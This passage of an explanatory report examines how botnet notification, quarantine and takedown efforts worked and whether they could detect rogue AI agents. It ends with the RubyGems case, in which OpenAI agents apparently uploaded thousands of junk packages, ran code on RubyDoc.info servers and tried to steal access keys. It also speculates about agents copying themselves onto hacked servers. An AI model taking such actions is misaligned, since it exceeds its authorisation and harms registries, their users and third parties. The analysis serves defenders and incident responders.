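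People at the German and Dutch centres said they had sent the Conficker data to ISPs. Asghari and colleagues suspect that the ISPs didn't act on it, at least not on a large scale, because a botnet without an operator seemed harmless. That was probably a mistake, since about 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker data. The overlap falls to 6% in a stricter day-by-day comparison, which is still high for two infections that were each rare among broadband customers.

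ISPs might dismiss a warning about a rogue agent for the same reason if the agent had already finished its task.

Finland is a more hopeful case. Its CERT, telecoms regulator and main ISPs have run a joint notification and clean-up system since 2005, and the country has had low infection rates for years, but the example of one wealthy country isn't enough to prove that the system is the reason. Two North American ISPs that voluntarily notified customers about Conficker also had relatively few infections, although they told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored the notices and others were soon reinfected.

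### Cutting customers off until they act

The ISP in the Mirai study could go further than emailing customers and put them in a "walled garden", a restricted connection that reached only 41 approved domains, including webmail, online banking and clean-up tools. Customers who tried to visit any other website saw a page that explained the infection. They could get out by filling in a form about how they had fixed the problem, asking the ISP's staff for help, or waiting 30 days. After two quarantines within 30 days, the form no longer worked and the customer had to talk to someone.

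Çetin, Altena and colleagues had already studied 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers at a medium-sized ISP, but without a comparison group. The Mirai study added a comparison group in a randomised trial between November 2017 and April 2018. When an infected customer appeared in Shadowserver's daily report, the researchers assigned them to the walled garden, an email with the same content, or no notice for 14 days.

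| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Walled garden and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

A quarantined device can't attack anyone outside, so it would look clean even if it were still infected. The researchers therefore kept watching for another 21 days and counted customers as still infected if they reappeared. The walled garden did significantly better than no notice (p = 0.036), but the difference was only about seven customers in forty. Results for the email group were indistinguishable from those for the group that got no notice.

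Most of the customers who heard nothing still got rid of Mirai, because the malware is usually held in a device's working memory and disappears when the device is switched off. About 37% of the infections in that group were seen once or twice and vanished within an hour. On the ISP's business network, where devices are more likely to stay on, only 58% were clean after 14 days. A server running an agent day and night is more like the business devices, so its operator may be less likely to stop the agent by accident.

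Email may have failed because many customers missed or forgot the message. Only 8 of the 16 emailed customers interviewed remembered getting it, while all 18 interviewed from the trial's walled garden group remembered theirs. Customers in the walled garden often misunderstood the problem, and nearly a third said they had run a virus scanner on their PC, which does nothing for an infected camera. But around 40% had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who only got an email.

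An operator whose server suddenly stops working will notice, and can switch off a rogue agent without understanding why it misbehaved. But a cloud company that asked operators what their agents had done would get some unreliable answers, since the customers' explanations were often wrong even about a well-known piece of malware.

Some of the customers interviewed ran small businesses on their home connections and lost money while in quarantine. Nine of the 76 were dissatisfied or angry, though 17 said they were satisfied with how the ISP had handled the quarantine. ISPs have much the same weak incentives as hosts, so Çetin and colleagues expected few of them to adopt walled gardens unless governments made them partly responsible for infections on their networks.

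### What national response teams add

National teams increasingly try to warn organisations before an attack succeeds. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced a pilot programme that looks for internet-facing systems with weaknesses commonly used by ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment to unlock them. The agency then notifies the systems' owners, focusing on critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies.

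The Record's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot* reports early results, with 641 notifications sent to government bodies, including schools and universities, and 440 to healthcare organisations. CISA finds many of the vulnerable systems through a scanning service with more than 7,600 participants. As with the hacked websites, some of the 800 fixes would probably have happened anyway.

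CISA also warns organisations when it learns that a ransomware attack may already be under way. *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* (DeGrazia) reports that CISA has sent more than 4,300 of these warnings since late 2022, and gives an estimate that they may have prevented $9 billion in damage, or about $2 million a warning. The estimate depends heavily on guesses about which attacks would have succeeded and how much they would have cost, so the number of warnings is the more useful figure.

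The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offers a similar free service, *Early Warning*, which notifies UK organisations of malicious activity. Germany's federal CERT, CERT-Bund, sent some of the notices in the German experiment with hacked websites, but got no better results than the other senders.

According to news reports collected in the Shadowserver Foundation's *Media Coverage*, attackers in autumn 2026 were exploiting a severe flaw in GitLab, which companies use to store and manage code. Three weeks after GitLab released a fix, Shadowserver still counted more than 1,000 unpatched servers. CISA ordered federal agencies to secure their servers within days, but it can't order private companies to do the same.

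The other case followed a cyberattack on supermarket refrigerators in France, in which some caught fire. Within days, the number of refrigerator controllers of one type that Shadowserver could reach over the internet fell from more than 550 to about 350. News of the fires probably contributed more to this drop than any official notice did.

Somebody has to pay for the scans behind these warnings. Shadowserver has relied mainly on an alliance of donors since October 2022, and the donors get a say in which threats it tackles next. It was still looking for more donors in July 2026, and Senki's *CEO's Wake Up!* argues that company heads should fund it. Asghari and colleagues had recommended that national anti-botnet programmes help pay for sinkholes, because ISPs can't act on data that nobody collects. Work on rogue agents would have to compete for this money with work on ransomware and other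 threats that already cost the donors a great deal.

### What these systems would record about a rogue agent

Suppose again that the shop owner's agent guesses passwords for the supplier's server from a rented machine. The four kinds of detection described above would produce very little:

| Method | What it records | What it would record here |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-wide scan | Devices with recognisable software or a known weakness | Perhaps a weakness in the supplier's server, but nothing about the agent |
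| Sinkhole | Machines that contact a botnet's old control domain | Nothing, because the agent doesn't belong to a botnet |
| Honeypot | Attacks on decoy systems | Nothing, unless the agent also tries other targets |
| Darknet | Traffic to unused addresses | Nothing, for the same reason |

Mirai is easy to find because it attacks random addresses and soon hits a decoy. Its connection requests also identify it, because a number in them that should be random always matches the target's address. The agent's task, by contrast, is to get one supplier's prices, which doesn't require connecting to anything else.

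An agent that searched widely for targets would be easier to notice. Honeypots would record its password guesses, and Shadowserver would send the cloud company the server's address in a report that looked much like one about a hacked server. If the agent did something less familiar, such as using an access key it had found to copy data through a company's normal interface, there might be no suspicious traffic to detect.

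The Shadowserver Foundation has begun to look for some AI agents. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily scans for 15 software frameworks that let language models search for weaknesses and break into systems with little human help. On 23 November 2026 the scans found about 4,200 copies of them that anyone could reach over the internet. One framework, ARTEX, made up around 70% of the copies on most days.

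Shadowserver saw far fewer attacking. In the two weeks to 23 November, its honeypots recorded more than 10,000 events from just over 80 addresses that it had identified as running such frameworks. Security teams also use these tools to test their own systems, so a copy on the internet may be legitimate. Network owners now get the addresses in free daily reports, labelled "ai-attack-framework" with the framework's name.

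The label gives a network more information than the usual abuse form, but it mostly helps with misused agents, because someone who installs an attack framework usually means to attack something, with or without permission. The label can't show whether an agent went beyond its instructions, and it identifies the framework but not the language model inside it. An ordinary shopping or coding agent that started hacking wouldn't get the label, since it doesn't run any of the 15 packages.

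Adding new labels also takes time. The code for CyberStrikeAI, one of the 15, appeared online on 8 November 2025. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* followed the servers running it in January and February 2026, and Shadowserver announced its daily scans in November 2026, a year after the code came out. Shadowserver may have moved faster once the danger was obvious. Criminals took up the new wave of AI hacking tools around the end of August 2026, and Shadowserver's published honeypot figures start on 9 November. Analysts could also download and study these frameworks, which they can't do with behavior that a model shows only occasionally.

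MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that security teams commonly use, has a similar gap. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, matched all 13,873 observations of malicious activity in one of its reports to categories in the catalogue. It found no entries for an AI system that runs the stages of an attack by itself or changes its plan along the way. A detector built on the catalogue could therefore correctly identify every step of a rogue agent's attack without recording that no person chose those steps.

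AI may improve detection. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) presents a UK programme to build AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks. Such agents might detect odd behaviour that no fingerprint covers, but they would need access to the logs that show it, which belong to the attacked company and the cloud provider.

Shadowserver has one advantage over any single abuse desk because it collects attacks from across the internet in one place. If many copies of the same agent started attacking honeypots in an unfamiliar way, its analysts could group the events, write a fingerprint and send labelled reports to thousands of networks. That would achieve the last of the five steps to a warning, which is joining separate incidents into a pattern. But if forty shop owners' agents each attacked only their own owner's supplier, none of them would touch a honeypot, so the analysts would have no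 events to group.

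## What did botnet takedowns achieve, and how did operators adapt?

Cleaning infected machines one household at a time is slow, so defenders also try to cut a whole botnet off from its operators. In a takedown, companies or police remove the servers, domains or accounts it depends on. This can silence hundreds of thousands of machines within hours, but the operators often return within weeks or months with a design that is harder to disrupt. Takedowns also tend to require months of collecting evidence from many victims, which few people would do for a single rogue AI agent.

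### How a botnet gets its orders

The operator's command server is a weak point because infected machines depend on it for instructions. The malware normally contains the server's address as a domain name, according to a CyberScoop story about the Kimwolf botnet, and investigators who take that name away from the operator can disrupt every machine at once.

Several companies can therefore interrupt a botnet without finding any of the infected machines. The hosting company can switch off the command server. If the company refuses, the upstream providers that connect it to the rest of the internet can disconnect it. A registrar can take away the domain name, and a registry, which runs all the names under an ending such as .com, can block a name before anyone buys it. Police can seize servers and domains with a court's permission and arrest the operators.

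Most of these measures leave the malware in place. The infected machines keep checking for commands, so an operator who recovers an address they contact regains control of them.

### McColo, 2008

McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California. Its customers included people who ran botnets, fake pharmacies and sites with child abuse images. Complaints about them had been ineffective, according to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009). Security people call such a company a bulletproof host because its customers stay online despite complaints.

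Brian Krebs, a journalist who wrote the *Washington Post*'s Security Fix blog, spent four months gathering evidence about McColo from the security industry. On Monday 10 November 2008, Krebs sent it to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two providers that managed more than 90% of McColo's connection to the internet, according to a copy of the story on the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators. The evidence had achieved nothing with McColo itself, but both providers withdrew their service, and McColo went offline on Tuesday.

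Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008) reported that botnets controlled from McColo were believed to have sent more than 75% of the world's spam. These botnets included Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock, three of the most prolific, according to eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*.

Estimates of the drop in spam after McColo went offline ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus saw about 60% fewer attempts to deliver spam, and thinks the lower estimates came from companies that counted only what was left after its blocklists had filtered their mail. Clayton's figures from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers fit this explanation. One of the provider's filters, which rejected messages to addresses that didn't exist, had stopped as many as 900,000 on some days before the shutdown, but only about 50,000 a day afterward. Rejections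 based on blocklists also fell by more than total spam did. The botnets had mostly been sending spam that was easy to block, so people behind good filters would have noticed less of a change.

The machines were still infected. When McColo got back online through another provider, Telia, the bots started sending spam again until Telia cancelled the connection a few hours later.

Srizbi's machines could also check other domains for commands. For about two weeks, the security company FireEye kept the operators out by registering those domains first. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that FireEye then couldn't afford to continue and that the operators regained control. By February 2009, Hines judged the shutdown's benefits relatively short-lived (*So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well*, 2009).

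### Conficker, 2009

National anti-botnet centres did little to speed up the slow clean-up of the Conficker worm, but its spread could be detected without anyone reporting it. For most of 20 November 2008, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing a range of addresses monitored by the research institute SRI International. By nine the next morning, the number had risen to 115,000 an hour.

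Conficker's author had planned for losing a domain. The first version generated 250 new domain names each day and tried all of them, so the author needed to register only one, while defenders had to control all 250. Researchers soon worked out how the malware generated the names and began buying them. A second version added its own 250 a day. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) puts the cost of registering all 500 names at thousands of dollars a day, with no clear end date.

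The registries could block the names for much less. In late January 2009, about two months after the worm appeared, Microsoft, several registries, Shadowserver and other security researchers began to organise what became the Conficker Working Group. ICANN waived its fees. Three companies managed five of the eight domain endings involved, and the Chinese registry agreed to block the names under .cn. By the time the group announced itself on 12 February, it had secured every Conficker domain for the next ten days.

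The author responded within weeks with a new version, Conficker C, which would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April. The names would be spread over more than 100 top-level domains, most of them run by national registries, and the group had less than three weeks to get those registries to cooperate. ICANN had never tried to contact them all in an emergency, and one registry accused it of making threats. Some said they needed court orders or that blocking the names would break domestic rules, but the vast majority took part.

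Increasing the number of names also made things harder for the author. Each machine would try only 500 of the 50,000. If it picked them at random and the author held *k* of the names, the chance of reaching a given machine on a given day would be about

*P* = 1 − (1 − 500/50,000)^*k* = 1 − 0.99^*k*

Under version C, one domain name that the defenders missed would give the malware's author a 1% chance of reaching a given machine, and 100 missed names would give about 63%. Under the earlier versions, a single missed name could let the author reach every machine that was switched on. In March the defenders overlooked two such names, which let more machines upgrade to version C. Nearly a million upgraded in all.

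Some of the group suspected that the 50,000 domain names were mainly meant to exhaust them. The bigger threat was probably a second feature of Conficker C, which let infected machines pass updates to each other without contacting any domain. Nothing happened on 1 April, but about a week later the author used those direct connections to install spam software and fake antivirus programs, which stayed on the machines until early May.

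Rendon's interviewees considered the blocking a success because the worm's author never regained control of the machines infected with the earlier versions. They are probably right, but the author doesn't seem to have tried very hard, perhaps partly because of the publicity. The group considered its biggest failure to be the infected machines that were never cleaned. A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still had one of the earlier versions.

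This work depended heavily on volunteers, many of whom worked nights and weekends. They also had to check domain names that already belonged to real websites. One was a Southwest Airlines site, which millions of infected machines would otherwise have contacted on 13 March.

The group warned the US government mostly through personal contacts at the FBI and other agencies. Rendon recommended an official procedure for such alerts, since relying on personal connections was "not sufficient or prudent". A warning about AI agents would have the same weakness if it depended on a researcher happening to know someone at the right company.

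### Emotet, 2021

Emotet began in 2014 as malware for stealing from bank accounts and grew into a botnet that installed other malicious software, according to NetSec.news. A group of researchers called Cryptolaemus began publicly tracking it in November 2018. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) credits the group with a crucial role in mapping the botnet and helping police take it down.

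Authorities in eight countries took control of the Emotet botnet's infrastructure in January 2021 (Eurojust, *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). They took over at least 700 servers (Paganini, *Operation Reacharound*, 2021). The police work took more than two years (Schneier, *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet Botnet*, 2021).

Police also arrested two people they believed had played key roles. On 25 April, German police led an operation that removed the malware from infected machines. The Conficker group had been unable to clean infected machines, and no host or registrar could have done so by cutting off a server.

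Emotet stayed quiet for almost ten months. On 15 November 2021, DShield's *Emotet Returns* (2021) recorded new emails with infected attachments, disguised as replies in conversations stolen from earlier victims. The traffic from newly infected machines looked much as it had before the takedown.

Haas, an analyst at the security company Cofense, had predicted after the takedown that Emotet would probably return within the year. The people in charge were still free, and the botnet had been too profitable to abandon lightly. Another botnet, TrickBot, had survived a similar takedown in October 2020 because its machines had a backup way of finding their operator.

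Emotet's absence took two years of police work to achieve and lasted less than a year. It is still the longest clear interruption among these cases.

### Four botnets in 2026

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or network with traffic from many machines at once. On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that specialised in these attacks: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four botnets had infected more than three million devices and issued over 316,000 attack commands. Some attacks reached about 30 terabits per second.

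Security companies had been following the botnets for months. *Kimwolf v7*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, dates Aisuru to August 2024 and attributes Kimwolf to the same operators. In December 2025 the Chinese research team XLab counted about 1.8 million devices in Kimwolf alone, mostly in homes, according to TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*. XLab saw unknown parties take down Kimwolf's command domains at least three times that month, and the botnet came back each time.

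US investigators could seize domains and servers with court warrants, while Canadian and German police targeted the people running the botnets. About twenty companies and nonprofits helped, including AWS, Google, Cloudflare and Shadowserver.

Cloudflare's counts of the largest attacks, those above one terabit per second, give a confusing picture:

| Period in 2026 | Attacks above one terabit per second |
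|---|---|
| January to March | 130 |
| April to June | 805 |
| July to September | 251 |

The number of the largest attacks rose sixfold just after the March takedown. Cloudflare suggests that the drop in the third quarter may reflect the takedown, but a delay of more than three months is hard to explain, and the count was still nearly twice that of the first quarter. Smaller attacks also increased. Cloudflare stopped 18.2 million attacks on networks in the third quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier.

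Other operations make the takedown's effect harder to isolate. Cloudflare (2026) thinks Operation PowerOFF, in which 21 countries targeted more than 75,000 customers of DDoS services, may have contributed to a decline after April. Woollacott (2026), in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, cites the security company Link11's finding that attacks on European organisations fell by 42% in the first half of 2026 but reached new highs in intensity. Nobody can know how many attacks there would have been without the March takedown, because it had no comparison group like the websites that received no notice in the notification experiments. A temporary benefit is plausible, but the public figures don't establish one.

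Kimwolf's operators had started to adapt before the seizures. On 3 February, more than six weeks earlier, Unit 42 found a new version with changes that its analysts attribute to the December disruptions. An arrest followed in May (Bada 2026, *Boîtiers Android TV*), but Unit 42 was still warning about the new version in August.

Botnets can also outlast a takedown by years. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) describes a server with signs that the Moobot botnet was still active after a court-authorised disruption in 2024.

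### How operators adapted

Each of the main adaptations prevents at least one of the five steps from a harmful act to a useful warning:

| Adaptation | Step it defeats | Defenders' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent changes of address and domain | The recipient acts, but the operator has already moved | Registries block future domains in advance |
| Peer-to-peer control | No central host can receive the report | Disrupt the connections between infected machines |
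| Hosts that ignore complaints | The recipient doesn't act | Go to the host's upstream providers, or list its addresses for others to block |
| Traffic through household connections | The report reaches a bystander | Help internet providers find the infected devices |
| Reliance on reputable services | Nobody notices, because the traffic looks normal | Look for devices with no reason to use the service |

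In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected machines pass instructions to each other. Sality used this design, lasted 23 years and infected more than 11 million devices. The security company CrowdStrike disrupted it on 31 August 2026 by manipulating the list of other machines that each infected machine kept (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*).

That operation cut off more than 15,000 infected computers (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). CrowdStrike had to study the malware in great detail and called the operation the most complex botnet takeover it had ever done. Police had been working on the case since 2017. Peer-to-peer control can therefore be defeated, but doing so takes far more work than seizing a domain name.

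Bulletproof hosting continued after McColo. *Bulletproof Hosting Watch* (kevlar-agent, 2026) tracks 25 networks known for bulletproof hosting. In the week to 2 November 2026, honeypots recorded 51,557 events from those networks, up 59% on the week before. The author is an automated agent and its coverage is incomplete, so the increase may mean little. Two machines produced almost half of the events. A host that acted on complaints could easily have stopped them, but these hosts don't, so complaints have to go to their upstream providers. Those providers have more to lose than a bulletproof host does, but they would have to drop a paying customer.

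Attackers can also hide behind household connections. A residential proxy passes someone else's traffic through a device in a home, so the victim's log contains the household's address. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a botnet that turns devices at the edge of a network into lasting proxies of this sort. Even if the victim's report is accurate and the internet provider finds the right customer, the attacker switches to a proxy in another home. Cloudflare offers networks a free feed of addresses that took part in DDoS attacks, and more than 800 networks have signed up. The feed helps them find infected devices, but it doesn't identify the person sending traffic through them.

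The new version of Kimwolf finds its command server by looking up the address in a directory on the Ethereum blockchain. The blockchain is a public record with copies on thousands of computers, so no registrar can remove the entry. The malware reads the directory through reputable public services that many other people use, so Unit 42 recommends watching for unusual requests from devices such as TV boxes instead of blocking the services outright.

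Kimwolf also imitates the Chrome browser when it attacks a website, which makes its requests hard to distinguish from those of real visitors. An AI agent can cause the same confusion without disguising itself, because many agents use a real browser.

### Are AI agents like botnets?

Unlike Emotet's operators, the shop owner whose agent guessed a supplier's passwords doesn't profit from the attack and would have no reason to rebuild anything after switching the agent off.

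If the agent's language model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can stop the agent too. The agent has to contact those servers repeatedly to decide what to do next, much as an infected machine gets orders from a command server. Unlike a botnet operator, the developer wants to prevent the attack, and it can cut the agent off without a court order or an alliance of registries if a report reaches it.

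A fix to the model would also spread much faster than the fix for Conficker did. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that Conficker exploited about a month before the worm appeared, but in January 2009 an estimated 30% of Windows computers still lacked it. When a developer changes a model on its own servers, customers don't have to install anything. But people who have downloaded a model's weights, the file of numbers that lets them run it on their own machines, keep the old version until they replace it.

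The comparison with botnets is more useful for agents that run on downloaded weights. These agents don't need the developer's servers, so the developer can't cut them off. Usually an operator still has a hosting account, and a report can go through the host as before. If the agent runs on a hacked server or a stolen cloud account, the registered customer is another victim and can switch the machine off, but can't explain what the agent was doing or where else it is running.

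An agent might also no longer have an operator, for example if it had copied itself to a server it broke into. Defenders would then have no one to arrest, and they might have no central server to seize. Each copy would need its own report and shutdown, and any copy that nobody found could start again elsewhere. A host that ignored complaints would be as useful to such an agent as to a botnet.

Such an agent could be easier to contain than Kimwolf because of the hardware it needs. A capable language model usually needs far more memory and computing power than a TV box or home router has, so most copies would have to run on servers in data centres, where a host can switch them off and someone notices the bill. This protection is only partial, since attackers already use hijacked cloud servers for DDoS attacks. Smaller models that run on ordinary computers would weaken it further.

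Responding takes time even when the operator is easy to find. Krebs needed four months for McColo, the Conficker researchers took about two months to organise, and the police needed more than two years for Emotet. Investigators had that much time because botnets repeat the same recognisable behaviour for months or years. A rogue agent may misbehave only once and then return to its normal work, such as collecting prices.

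The people who assembled the evidence in these cases mostly worked outside the abuse desks. A journalist did it for McColo, a group of enthusiasts for Emotet, and security researchers for Conficker and Kimwolf. They already had a name for what they were tracking and could recognize new cases of it. Anyone doing the same for the forty shop owners' agents would have to start without a name, then take the evidence to the model's developer, much as Krebs took his evidence about McColo to the companies that kept it online.

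## Why was the agent flood at RubyGems handled as ordinary spam?

In May 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI uploaded more than 2,000 junk packages to RubyGems, the main package registry for the Ruby programming language. The registry's staff stopped the flood in about two days. The analysts who examined it at the time assumed a person was behind it. No one publicly connected it to OpenAI for four months, although hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names.

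The RubyGems case should have been easier than that of the forty shop owners. All the packages went to one registry, where anyone could download them. OpenAI had developed the model and was also running the agents, so a single message would have reached both the developer and the operator. There seems to be no public record of anyone sending such a message to OpenAI or its cloud provider before September.

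### The flood and the clean-up

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) dates the agents' first package to 5 May and the first with "oai" in its name to 8 May. Nobody seems to have noticed these early uploads.

On Monday 11 May, monitoring software from the security company Mend.io flagged more than 120 new packages. According to the company's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, some of them contacted UK government websites once installed, and others probed RubyGems for weaknesses. Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend.io and is on the RubyGems security team, confirmed that the packages were malicious and removed them.

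Mensfeld then investigated how anyone could publish so many packages so quickly, and found a flaw in the way RubyGems handled new accounts. Before the fix went live, the agents used the flaw to open thousands of accounts and upload far more packages. RubyGems closed sign-ups on 12 May, citing "an ongoing DDoS attack" in a status notice reproduced in IsDown's *Temporarily disabling new user registrations* (2026). Risky Business' *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* says this was probably just a loose name for the flood of packages.

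RubyGems said on 13 May that the spam had stopped and that it had removed more than 500 packages. It planned to limit how fast anyone could create accounts and to switch on a firewall before reopening sign-ups, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*. Sign-ups reopened on 16 May. Existing users could install and publish packages throughout, as Adlam notes in *RubyGems May Attack*.

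Counts of the packages vary widely. Mend reported tens of thousands, but it published that figure while sign-ups were still closed. Kitts and colleagues later examined the public packages and counted more than 2,000 submissions on 11 and 12 May. Their count is probably the safer one to use.

After the clean-up, the agents published five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June. These were few enough to look like the junk packages that a registry routinely deletes.

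### What the analysts thought they had found

Socket, another company that monitors packages, named the campaign GemStuffer. *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government* (Edwards, 2026) describes scripts that collected pages from the websites of three London councils, put the text into Ruby packages and published the packages on RubyGems, where anyone could retrieve the pages. The pages contained meeting calendars and agendas that the councils had already made public.

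Edwards suggested this might be spam, a trial version of a self-spreading program, an automated scraper that used RubyGems for storage, or a deliberate test of how to abuse a registry. The scraper explanation was close to the truth, but Edwards assumed the author was human. One detail of the code looked to Edwards like "confident, experienced Ruby authorship", and the use of three access keys looked like a precaution in case RubyGems cancelled one.

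Both observations fit AI agents equally well. Language models can write competent Ruby, and agents that each opened their own account would have separate keys. Mend's analysts also assumed a human attacker. They saw that many packages contacted the same government websites and concluded, "Someone planned this." On the day sign-ups closed, the security news site The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody knew who was responsible.

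GemStuffer went to strange lengths to obtain public information, such as Lambeth council's calendar, which anyone can read on the council's website. OpenAI said in September that its agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet", which suggests that they couldn't open the pages in the ordinary way and went through the registry instead. They also ran their own code on RubyDoc.info, a site that builds documentation for Ruby packages, and tried to steal other users' access keys through a flaw in RubyGems.

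Given methods like these, it isn't surprising that analysts thought they were dealing with a criminal. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026), a blog post named after the report it discusses, quotes a code comment in which an agent called its script a "malicious crawler". A reader of that comment was unlikely to think of a harmless research task.

The detour would also have misdirected any complaint from the councils. At least some of the requests to their websites came from RubyDoc.info's servers, so a council that looked up the address in its log would have traced the request to RubyDoc.info, which hadn't created it. RubyDoc.info's operators could then have found the package behind the request, but would still have needed to work out who uploaded it.

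### Why deleting the packages seemed to be enough

Registries delete malicious packages routinely. RubyGems' *Update on Malicious Gems Removal* (2025) says that the registry's own systems detect 70–80% of the packages it removes and that it doesn't announce every removal. The registry for the programming language Rust used to publish a blog post about each malicious package. *crates.io* (Harvey, 2026) announced the end of that practice because most of the packages showed no sign of real use and the posts were "generating noise, rather than signal".

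GemStuffer's packages would have counted as noise too. The Hacker News reported that many had few or no downloads. Marty Haught of Ruby Central, the nonprofit that runs RubyGems, called the wider flood "a coordinated spam-publishing campaign" and said it had not compromised any existing packages.

This is a sensible way to run a registry, because its main job is to protect the people who install packages, and deleting a bad package protects them no matter who uploaded it. But this approach means registries put the least effort into investigating packages that hurt nobody, and a rogue agent that is only using the registry to store its results will produce that kind of package.

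Analysts also had a more urgent problem that week than a few thousand packages full of council agendas. A self-spreading attack on npm, the JavaScript package registry, compromised hundreds of packages and stole developers' passwords and keys.

### The same names in a malware database

Some of the packages turned up again in July in a public database of malicious packages kept by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. OSV, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, displays the database's entries.

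OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026), dated 7 July, covers a package named oaicx2721076. The security company ReversingLabs supplied the information, and OpenSSF imported it two days later. The entry identifies the package and its version, but its details field is empty. It does not record who made the package, what it did or which other packages it belonged with.

The entry for another package, oaifx9667097, followed 27 seconds later as OSV's *MAL-2026-8205* (2026). The two entries' serial numbers are 46 apart, so ReversingLabs was probably filing dozens of entries automatically. Both packages are on the list that Kitts and colleagues published in September.

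The database worked as intended, since a program that checks packages against it needs only the name and version. The security industry could also see the letters "oai" in its entries about nine weeks before the public attribution. But a name like oaicx2721076 looks like random characters, as the names of junk packages often do. Someone would have had to read many entries together to notice that the letters recurred.

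### How the packages led to OpenAI

Kitts and colleagues published their report on 11 September for the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers. They credit Jonas Wiedermann-Möller with discovering that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. A week earlier, members of the group had described agents using a dormant German wiki as a message board, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own.

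Some of the new evidence was weak. The researchers ran several packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it rated them as entirely AI-generated. That doesn't establish that agents were acting by themselves, because criminals also use language models to write code. The names point more specifically to OpenAI, but anyone could have entered them. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in the name, fifteen gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a Gmail address beginning with "openai".

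Willison found the resemblance to the wiki agents most convincing. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), 1,397 packages mentioned a page-retrieval service that the wiki agents had also used heavily, and the June packages sought 49 of the same files. This evidence would have been very hard to fake, because an impostor in June would have had to copy the habits of agents that the public didn't yet know about.

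OpenAI then confirmed the link. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026), the company said its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". It said it would keep investigating as part of a wider review of what its agents had done during training and evaluation.

That settles whose agents they were. RubyGems had been unable to establish this from its own evidence, according to Adlam, even though it ran the service the agents had attacked. Other parts of the story are less certain:

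- **No person directed the attack.** This is very likely, but it depends mostly on OpenAI's description of the tasks as benign. Kitts and colleagues had only the public packages and couldn't see the agents' instructions or reasoning. Council calendars do look like the subject of a routine lookup exercise, and OpenAI had no apparent reason to attack RubyGems. If the description is accurate, these were rogue agents in the sense used here, because nobody had authorised the methods.
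- **The agents tried to steal keys.** Code in the packages shows the attempt. RubyGems found no evidence that it succeeded, while Kitts and colleagues say they don't know. RubyGems discovered the flaw independently and fixed it on 9 July, about two months after the attempt. OpenAI didn't mention the attempted theft in its statement.
- **OpenAI never told RubyGems.** Kitts and colleagues heard this from people in the RubyGems community, so it is second-hand.

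### Seven days to contain, 122 more to attribute

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the first upload |
|---|---|---|
| Agents upload their first package | 5 May | 0 |
| Mend flags more than 120 packages | 11 May | 6 |
| RubyGems closes sign-ups | 12 May | 7 |
| RubyGems reports that the spam has stopped | 13 May | 8 |
| RubyGems reopens sign-ups | 16 May | 11 |
| Agents upload 83 more packages | 18 June | 44 |
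| ReversingLabs' entries for the "oai" packages | 7 July | 63 |
| Kitts and colleagues name OpenAI | 11 September | 129 |

RubyGems defended its registry quickly, getting through the first four of the five steps to a warning, from noticing to acting, within about a day of Mend's alert. It had an unusual advantage because Mensfeld worked for Mend and could also delete the packages. Mend says that its monitoring produces most of the malicious-package reports that RubyGems receives. The supplier in the invented case, who fills in a cloud company's form, has no such connection to that company.

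The process failed as a warning about rogue agents at the third step, reaching the right party. RubyGems could delete packages and block accounts, but only OpenAI could stop the agents or change the model, and nobody is known to have told OpenAI. The agents published 88 packages after the clean-up, which shows that blocking accounts is of limited use when an agent can open new ones.

The fifth step, joining separate reports into a pattern, took until September. The public attribution came 122 days after sign-ups closed. It might have taken much longer if researchers hadn't already learned what to look for by studying the wiki.

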